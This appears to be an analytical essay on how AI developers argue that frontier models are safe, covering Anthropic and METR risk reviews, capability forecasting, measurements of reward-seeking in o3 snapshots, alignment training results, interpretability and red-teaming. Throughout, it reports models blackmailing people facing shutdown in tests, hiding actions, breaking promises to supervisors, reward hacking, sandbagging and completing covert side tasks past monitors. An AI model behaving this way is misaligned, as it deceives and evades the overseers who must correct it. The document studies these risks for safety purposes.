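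Anthropic thinks models at or below the current frontier are very unlikely to have adopted a strategy of concealing their goals and waiting for the right moment to act without earlier failures giving a warning. Some model would probably try to conceal its goals and fail before any model succeeded. In the pilot report, Anthropic also argued that waiting for the right moment would take more situational awareness and complex reasoning than its recent models plausibly had. Both arguments assume that capabilities improve gradually. If one model can't conceal its goals and the next conceals them well, developers will never see the failed attempts that were supposed to warn them.

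In its 2025 review, METR relied on continuity with earlier models where it found the other evidence weakest. It thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic had underestimated how much the model's ability to recognise tests might distort the results. Experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities made METR less worried about both problems. So the outside reviewer was using the record of earlier models to cover gaps in the tests, and that record came from similar tests and monitoring.

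### The EU's rule for similarly safe models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It allows a narrower comparison, in which a developer treats a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, broadly one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would raise the risk. If these conditions hold, the developer can skip some of the required work, including independent external evaluation. If the reference model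 later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or finish the assessment.

This rule does not apply to a model clearly more capable than its reference, so it would not cover most of the releases for which Anthropic has made continuity arguments. It is closer to Anthropic's (2026) May assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low with its current safeguards, and that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond Claude Mythos Preview, which it had assessed the month before.

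This kind of comparison is safer because the new model should not be able to do anything the reference model could not. It doesn't establish that the new model's goals are equally good. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5, a later model, behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview, about as well as Opus 4.8, and better than all other earlier Claude models. The small change supports the idea that successive models resemble each other, but newer models do not always behave better.

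Small differences can also add up. Suppose each release carries 10% more risk than the last, an increase too small for any test to detect. After ten releases the risk is 2.6 times the original, and after twenty it is 6.7 times. A developer can limit this drift by comparing every model with the same fully assessed reference model instead of with its immediate predecessor.

### Forecasting what the next model can do

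To plan safeguards, a developer needs some idea of how capable its next model will be before the model exists. Errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as developers use more computation, roughly along the curve

*L* = *E* + *kC*⁻ᵇ

Here *L* is the model's average error, *C* is the amount of computation, *E* is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and *k* and *b* are constants that developers estimate from smaller models. If *b* is 0.05, using five times as much computation removes about 8% of the error above *E*. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Such forecasts of average error on text don't show when a model will first be able to break into a computer network.

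Developers also improve their methods, so they often measure progress in "effective compute". METR defines this as the computation it would have taken to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic uses it in its risk reports to limit what counts as gradual progress. A model needs a new assessment if gains in pretraining are equivalent to at least five times the computation used for the last covered model, or if it goes through at least five times as many attempts in reinforcement learning. METR saw Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective compute from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 but could not directly verify it. Three successive fourfold increases would each fall below the limit but together amount to a 64-fold increase.

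METR bases its own forecasts on the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the length is one hour for today's best model, the trend predicts two hours in seven months. If the doubling time fell to four months, the length would reach about 3.4 hours in the same period. Research listed in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) examines how much these results depend on modelling assumptions.

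Every such trend relies on test scores, which can mislead if a model is "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse than it can. In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that sandbagging could not easily explain why Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, since its performance fitted a gradual trend across earlier models. If sandbagging were the explanation, models would have had to go quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable and both able and willing to fake unreliability. Anthropic also thought a misaligned model would gain little from sandbagging, because unreliable models get less access. METR countered that such a model could benefit from misleading researchers about the long-term trend while it waited for a better opportunity. METR also recommended that Anthropic predict performance in advance more often, to show how good its forecasts are and reveal surprises.

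### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic's best estimate was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year, though it had little confidence in this. Its survey of 16 technical staff was consistent with that estimate, as nobody rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the one before. In April it published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was well above the trend.

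Anthropic's system card for the model, a document of test results that it publishes with each release, measures the change with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method examiners use to compare people who sat different papers. In its usual form, a model of ability θ scores about

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *d*, where *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Anthropic fitted about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks this way, then plotted the ability of its own best models over time. It divided the slope of the recent part of the line by the slope of the earlier part. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the change. The uncertainty is large because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different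 choice of benchmarks would shift its score.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* applied a similar method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The improvement varied greatly between tests. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known weaknesses in real software, Anthropic's score rose from 0.67 with Opus 4.6 to 0.83 with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a formal version of that task. A developer who followed only CyberGym would have seen a good year's progress and missed that the ability to write Firefox exploits went from almost absent to dependable in one release.

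Opinion differs on whether the jump marks a lasting change. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online analysis, suggests that it may have come from an unusually large amount of computation, in which case later models could fall back towards the old pace. A reader's comment on another copy of the analysis quotes Anthropic's figures for the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, which place it about one point above the earlier trend line. That line rises by about 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of it. This gives a safety case limited reassurance, because a trend through the Opus models would have predicted the next Opus model well but missed the more capable model that Anthropic had already built.

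Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview responds by giving the continuity argument "less overall weight". Anthropic still thinks the argument has some force because the aspects of development that matter most for alignment had changed less than capability had. Critics thought this was still too much weight. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the argument weak and notes that Anthropic had more or less admitted this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of new models, says in *Claude Mythos* that he dislikes continuity arguments in general and this one especially.

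Anthropic says that it uses Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model, and that the model is better at working around restrictions. It concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, and that the risk it posed was very low but higher than for earlier models. A more capable model with wider permissions may therefore be less safe than its predecessor even if it is equally well aligned, because the same rare lapse can do more harm.

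### Whether AI will speed up its own development

Progress could stop being gradual if AI models took over much of the work of building better ones. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully replace its researchers. Its automated tests no longer gave much support for this. The model had reached the top of the scale on most tasks in one set. In another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could no longer rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher above 0.6. The case therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought this more likely than not.

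In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. The lowest answer the survey offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw none. Staff read at the start of the survey that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and METR thought this might have nudged them towards lower estimates. Anthropic followed up with each of the five people who had at first given higher answers. One never directly answered the question afterwards, and Anthropic had wrongly counted that person as a no, as METR noted in its original version of the review.

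METR also objected to the reasoning, because AI could speed up research enormously without replacing everyone, for instance by writing all the code and running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction. It added that Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator of automation in other dangerous fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that those fields would be automated later.

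METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field. The track-record argument is reasonable, but that record did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR's conclusion also covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Mythos Preview, which was already in use when METR finished.

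Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking AI had not caused the jump to Mythos Preview. The people responsible for the main advances told Anthropic they had made them without significant help from AI. When Anthropic looked into early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but computing power also limits progress, and Anthropic thought doubling the overall pace would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would then speed it up by about 30%. That estimate is sensitive to the assumed exponent. Anthropic also says it is less confident that Mythos Preview falls short of the threshold for automated research than it was for any previous model. In a new survey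 of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so within three months with better software around it.

### Do dangerous abilities arrive gradually?

People who expect gradual progress can explain some apparent jumps as products of how tests are scored. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. The underlying skill has improved steadily, but a developer who counts only completed attacks sees the ability appear suddenly, while one who measures the individual steps can anticipate it.

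Gradualists can also point to the misbehaviour seen so far. In tests with extreme scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, but it nearly always described openly what it was doing. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally tried to hide their actions, and Anthropic caught them. If models get better at concealment slowly, developers will have a series of failed attempts to learn from. Opus 4.7's return to the trend also suggests that one large jump need not lead to continual acceleration.

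The arithmetic of the 50-step attack also supports the other side. Harm depends on the completed attack, so a safeguard that was adequate when the model succeeded at 90% of steps can be badly inadequate at 99%, even if the model improved smoothly. Predicting this requires someone to have identified the right steps in advance and measured them, and Anthropic's own tests did not lead it to forecast the size of the Mythos jump. A developer that trains a much larger model can also cover many months of a smooth trend in a single release, leaving no intermediate model to learn from.

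On this evidence, it is reasonable to assume gradual progress in overall capability, but not in any single dangerous skill. A continuity argument is weakest when that skill is concealment. To argue that Mythos Preview was unlikely to be pervasively misaligned, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 lacked the covert capability to hide misaligned goals reliably across such extensive use, so its clean record was evidence that it had no such goals. Each time a more capable model becomes the predecessor, the developer has to show again that the model could not hide such goals, because a model that was better at hiding them would leave an equally clean record.

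## Arguing from how a model was trained and how it works

To distinguish a safe model from one that hides harmful goals well, a developer needs evidence about why the model behaves as it does. A mechanistic argument uses such evidence about how a system was built or how it works inside to infer how it will behave in new conditions.

Engineers argue this way about steel. If a beam rests on supports at both ends and carries a load *F* in the middle, the greatest stress in it is

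σ = *FL* / 4*S*

where *L* is the distance between the supports and *S* depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. Suppose laboratory tests on small samples show that the steel starts to bend permanently at 250 million newtons per square metre. A four-metre beam with an *S* of 0.0005 cubic metres will then hold about 125,000 newtons, the weight of nearly 13 tonnes. The engineer knows this before anyone has loaded the beam, and can do the same for a beam of a size nobody has ever made.

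The calculation works only if the engineer knows which causes matter. For example, the formula leaves out rust and the cracks that grow under repeated light loads. AI developers have tried to argue from what the training rewards, what they find inside the network, and theories about what a training method should produce.

### What the training rewards

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have harmful goals because its training gave it little incentive to acquire them. Such an incentive could come from reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with scoring rules. If a model spent a simulated year running a company for profit, it might learn that it scores better by gaining control over money and people. Anthropic says it does not use tasks that run for extremely long periods or act on the real world, and that its environments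 are generally too narrow to reward power-seeking directly.

Anthropic knew of no satisfactory definition of "narrow", so it tried to quantify its researchers' intuition. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 the full training code and asked it to score every environment from 0 (a typical, well-bounded task) to 100 (highly concerning). Anthropic told it to consider whether the task encouraged a model to pursue goals in the wider world, and whether gathering resources, gaining influence or avoiding shutdown would help a model score well. Opus 4.5 gave no environment more than 18, though the scoring failed to run on a small minority of environments.

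This exercise covered nearly all the environments instead of a sample, and Anthropic published the instructions, so outsiders can criticise them. It would probably have caught a task that openly rewarded taking over a simulated company. But a score of 18 out of 100 is not a probability. To interpret it, readers would need to know how Opus 4.5 scores environments built to reward power-seeking, and Anthropic's description of the exercise does not include that comparison. The scorer is also an Anthropic model, so trust in its scores depends partly on the continuity argument.

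A low maximum score also cannot rule out a habit that many environments each reward a little. For example, a model can earn reward in mathematics, coding and customer service by working out what will score well and producing it, though none of those tasks appears to teach power-seeking.

Anthropic thinks the main foreseeable route to harmful goals is reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by rigging the tests that a program has to pass. Models that learn to cheat like this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. In its riskiest training environments, Anthropic uses "inoculation prompting", telling the model that the shortcut is allowed so that taking it does not teach the model to defy instructions. The environments that scored highest in the exercise were mathematics problems with prompts of this kind. Despite the large increase in reinforcement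 learning for Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw no significant rise in reward hacking, apart from a moderate increase in over-eager behaviour when the model operated a computer through its screen.

Anthropic concluded from this only that any model trained by its current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous goals. To conclude that the chance was very low, it also relied on its test results and the model's limited ability to deceive during testing.

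### How a trait can spread without being the target

A trait can become more common in training even if no scoring rule mentions it, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In a simple version, training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward *r*. The average level of a trait *s* then changes by

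Cov(*s*, *r*) / *r̄*

where *r̄* is the average reward and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and the reward tend to go together.

Suppose 20% of the payments company's coding answers sound very confident. Confident answers pass the automatic tests 70% of the time, and the others pass 50% of the time. The covariance between sounding confident and passing is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, and the average reward is 0.54. One round of selection therefore raises the confident share by 0.032 / 0.54, from 20% to about 26%, even though the tests did not measure tone. If no answer had sounded confident at the start, the share would have stayed at zero.

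The researchers tested the idea by using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train an artificial policy small enough for exact calculation. The equation tracked the trait very closely. This partly supports Anthropic's argument, because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a kind of scheming that never occurs. It also means an audit of what each task is supposed to reward can miss traits that happen to accompany good scores.

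In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate pressures that make a trait more common during training. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, because they can be reinforced more often than task-specific ones. If a model practises one task 1,000 times, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task's own trick can be reinforced at most ten times, but a strategy that works on every task can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

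*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. Even if a model is very unlikely to think about reward at the start of training, enough variety in training can make thinking about reward dominant by the end. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so for each tenfold drop in the starting probability, variety must increase by a roughly constant factor to compensate.

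### Whether a model follows its developer or its grader

Training can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a game-playing program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Nobody watching it during training could have told the difference. A language model could similarly learn to do whatever it believes its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, this "reward-seeking" looks the same as good behaviour.

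To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader prefers a feature *f*, such as a certain style of code, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when the developer prefers *f*)

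A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the developer has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of about zero. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains why the test sets the grader's preference against the developer's. A model that learned only which style the grader liked might adopt it because it assumed that users liked it too.

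The researchers applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning for capability, with no safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more across 14 coding evaluations. In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
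|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the invented documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. It became honest once it believed that its grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested it in that state would see it keep 91% of its promises, but would learn little about how it would behave when it expected no grading.

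Reading the model's written reasoning would not have been enough to find this. In targeted tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in about 31% of transcripts but acted to please it in about 40%. The researchers also checked their measure on a model that others had trained to cheat on coding tests, which had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

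These snapshots were not finished products, and the effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model care more about its grader, but nobody can yet predict from a description of the training whether it will. Anthropic's scoring exercise would not answer that question, because its instructions covered power-seeking and large-scale goals, and a model can learn to please its grader without either.

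### What alignment training carries over

Developers also train good behaviour on purpose. Anthropic says it tried to give Opus 4.6 traits such as honesty and warmth that would carry over to new situations, as they would in a wise person. A developer can test whether traits carry over by training a model in one kind of situation and measuring its behaviour in a very different one.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional test scenarios. They fine-tuned it on different material and measured the average rate of such behaviour. They give the amount of material in tokens (short fragments of text).

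| Extra training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was the material least like the tests, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like material. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

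Training on test-like dilemmas improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. If a developer trains a model on dilemmas like those in its tests, the tests may therefore fail to detect misbehaviour that the training has not fixed.

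Kutasov and colleagues propose that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of it probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The explanation also implies that training on stories of AIs behaving well should help. Training on such stories and on documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the tests. This is a good example of a mechanistic argument because the proposed cause predicts behaviour in new conditions and the experiment could have proved it wrong.

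The researchers concede that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work, which limits their ability to predict results in new settings. They also ran most of their experiments on small and mid-sized models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Brown and Young (2026) started from the premise that the field has no principled way to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

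Varied training seems to have both benefits and risks. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding varied instructions and unneeded tools to safety exercises helped good behaviour generalise, whereas van der Weij and colleagues predict that variety favours reward-seeking. Both can be right, because varied training strengthens whatever behaviour works in every setting. That helps if the rewards match what the developer wants, but is harmful if a model can game them. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

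Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another researcher at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer can therefore cite good training as evidence about new conditions only if it has checked that this particular training carries over, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

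### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as "this code has an error" or "I am deceiving someone". In principle, this could expose a model that is waiting for a chance to act unsafely, since its internals should differ from those of a safe model even while its behaviour is the same. Anthropic included such analysis in its tests of Opus 4.6. It also said that the limited work of this kind on models such as Opus 4.5 gave it further reassurance that they were not waiting for such a chance.

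A clean inspection is more reassuring if the inspection would be likely to find a harmful goal when the model has one. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 2% chance that its model has a harmful goal, and its tools would find such a goal 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.8%. If the tools would find the goal only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 1.8%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting flaws in models and searching for them, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

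Interpretability researchers originally hoped to understand networks more as an engineer understands a beam. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but has moved over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) had already described a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Earlier that year, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, had listed the field's unsolved problems.

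Part of the reason for Anthropic's change is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers therefore need tools that detect bad behaviour from activations alone. They also need to work out why a model misbehaved, after incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These uses are valuable, but they help a developer notice or explain misbehaviour once it has begun, while a developer making a safety case for new conditions needs to predict it.

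Some practitioners are more hopeful that networks can be fully understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. In one well-known image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers.

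If that is right, it removes a large obstacle. But the engineer needed a formula for the whole beam as well as the strength of the steel. Nobody has an equivalent formula for calculating, from what each neuron responds to, what the model will do over a week of unsupervised work.

### The extrapolator's circle

Even someone who understood a model perfectly under test conditions would have to show that the same mechanism operates under new ones. The philosopher Daniel Steel called the difficulty of showing this the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about biology and social science. For example, researchers test chemicals on rats because they cannot deliberately poison people. To apply the results to people, they have to know that the chemical works the same way in both species. But if they knew enough about its effects on people to establish that, they would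 not need the rats. Trott suggests in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many difficulties in language model research are questions about this kind of extrapolation.

Steel replies that researchers can compare only the stages where the two cases are likely to differ in ways that matter, rather than the whole mechanism. Late stages are especially useful, because earlier differences can affect the outcome only through them. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but much less readily in mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive substance and then neutralises some of it. Mice do this second step far better than rats. Researchers can study the step in human liver tissue, where it is more like the rat's. This gives them good reason to treat rats as the better guide to the risk in humans, without testing whether aflatoxin causes cancer in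 people.

The payments company could try something similar before it lets its assistant release changes on its own. It could run the same tasks in a simulation with and without that permission, and compare the model's internal activity just before it writes code. If nothing relevant changed, the company would have some evidence that its old tests still applied, without waiting for failures.

The method is harder to use on AI models than on livers. Biologists already knew which stages were likely to differ between species, but there is no such list for AI models, and few people would have guessed that an AI's name in a story affects whether it sabotages research. Biologists could also study human liver tissue, whereas the company can't study next year's users and software. It can only study a simulation of them, and then has to argue that the simulation is realistic. Steel's reply shows that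 extrapolation need not be circular, but it requires background knowledge that AI developers mostly lack.

### A safety case built on debate

Developers can reduce the problem by continuing to train a model after deployment, so that the new conditions become part of its training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) includes this step. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent's work may be too difficult for people to check unaided.

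In debate training, one copy of a model defends an answer and another tries to expose its flaws. A human judge decides which was more convincing, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. The safety case has four main premises:

1. **The agent has become good at debate.** The developer can measure how well it debates, but must also show that it explored enough strategies in training and did not hold back its best ones.
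2. **An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.** This depends on a theory of what the best play looks like, and on judges who are reliable enough. It also assumes that honesty on the training questions extends to similar research questions.
3. **The agent will not become much less honest in deployment.** This is where the argument crosses most directly from training to deployment. The developer supports the premise by continuing to train the agent on the work it is actually doing.
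4. **The deployment can tolerate some errors.** Continued training corrects mistakes after they happen, so it protects people only if no small set of mistakes is catastrophic.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. An agent that is dishonest in one task out of 1,000 will produce about ten dishonest results over 10,000 tasks. Ten minor errors scattered at random might do no harm, but ten false results in the safety tests of the next model could be disastrous, even though the average error rate is the same in both cases.

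The findings on o3 are also relevant to this design. An agent that is honest only because its grader rewards honesty might stay honest as long as the debates continue, which is an advantage of continuing the training indefinitely. But it would be dangerous if it could tell which tasks nobody would debate.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases start too late. This applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies how a developer would have to train the agent for the argument to hold. The sketch concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better ones before they can rely on it. AISI has based the alignment part of its research agenda on the open problems the sketch identifies.

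## Arguing from deliberate attempts to make a model fail

A developer that cannot predict a model's behaviour from its training can still try to make it misbehave. The developer can hire people to attack the model, place it in simulated situations that encourage harmful behaviour, or instruct it to cause harm and check whether the safeguards prevent it. If the model passes these tests under conditions worse than those expected in deployment, the developer infers that it will be safe once deployed. Bank regulators reason similarly when they ask whether a bank would survive a severe recession.

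Testers who deliberately try to make a model fail don't have to wait for rare conditions to turn up. If one request in a million triggers a serious fault in the payments company's assistant, its 2,000 ordinary test tasks had only about a one-in-500 chance of including such a request. Specialists who know what tends to confuse coding models might trigger the fault once in every 1,000 attempts, so 2,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of triggering it at least once.

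### What a failed search assumes

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Searchers tried hard to make the system fail in a particular way, and did not succeed.
2. They were at least as capable as whatever might cause that failure in use, and had as much time, information and access.
3. The system they attacked is the one people will use, and it behaves the same way in both settings.
4. They would have recognised a failure if they had caused one.
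5. The system is therefore unlikely to fail in that way in use.

The second premise is usually the hardest to support. If the danger is an unlucky accident, a skilled attacker is probably a harsher test than chance. For hostile users, Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework requires a red team (people who attack a system on its developer's behalf) to be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers, so a developer must identify the likely attackers and estimate their resources and motivation.

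The attacker could also be the model itself. Clymer and colleagues think a red team has advantages over a moderately capable model, because it knows the safeguards, can try again after each failure and can use AI help. They doubt these advantages would hold against a model that can devise plans no human would think of.

The third premise can fail for mundane reasons. Three days after publishing its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of a stress test on its monitoring system to say that the testers had attacked one key component, not the whole system. The premise also fails if a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested.

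Testers may find no failures because they never got the model to try properly. One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 measured whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, but often enough that it would still happen in a large deployment. Anthropic concluded that the test fell well short of drawing out the model's real ability, and placed no confidence in the result. In another test, the model had to complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. Opus 4.6 did better than earlier models, but succeeded only 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model with similar skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. However, Anthropic had not fine-tuned Opus 4.6 for sabotage, so the model's full ability may be higher than the test showed.

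Even an excellent red team will miss some rare inputs, so Clymer and colleagues treat passing its attacks as necessary but not sufficient. They suggest adding redundancy, as in a car where each wheel has its own brake and a rare cable failure does not cause a crash. A developer could similarly have two other models check everything an AI agent does, so that harm requires three failures at once. The red team can then concentrate on whatever might make all three fail together, such as an attack that works on every model or a mistake they all learned from the same training data. Releasing the system in stages helps with independent failures, because the developer can see their rate rise before they start to coincide, but failures with a shared cause may give no such warning.

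### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A developer who learns that attackers needed forty hours to get past a model's safeguards still has to work out whether forty hours is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate harm from such a result. Its example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The assistant's safeguards include training to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks and account bans.

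Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need. Red-team members try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many each member obtains against the time spent. It adds time for the accounts that a real user would have lost to bans. The estimated harm per year is then

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of people who make an attempt each year, *D* is the average damage if one succeeds, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting *t* succeeds. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

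Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and half give up after 30 days and half after 90. With an assistant that has no safeguards, the first group has a 0.2% chance of success each and the second 1%, which gives 0.6 successes a year. The red team finds that for each day of useful help, a person must spend two more days getting around the safeguards. People who try for 90 days now make only 30 days' progress and have a 0.2% chance, while those who try for 30 days make ten days' progress and have perhaps a 0.02% chance. The total falls to 0.11 successes a year. If there would have been 0.05 successes a year without any AI, the safeguards have cut the added risk from 0.55 successes a year to 0.06.

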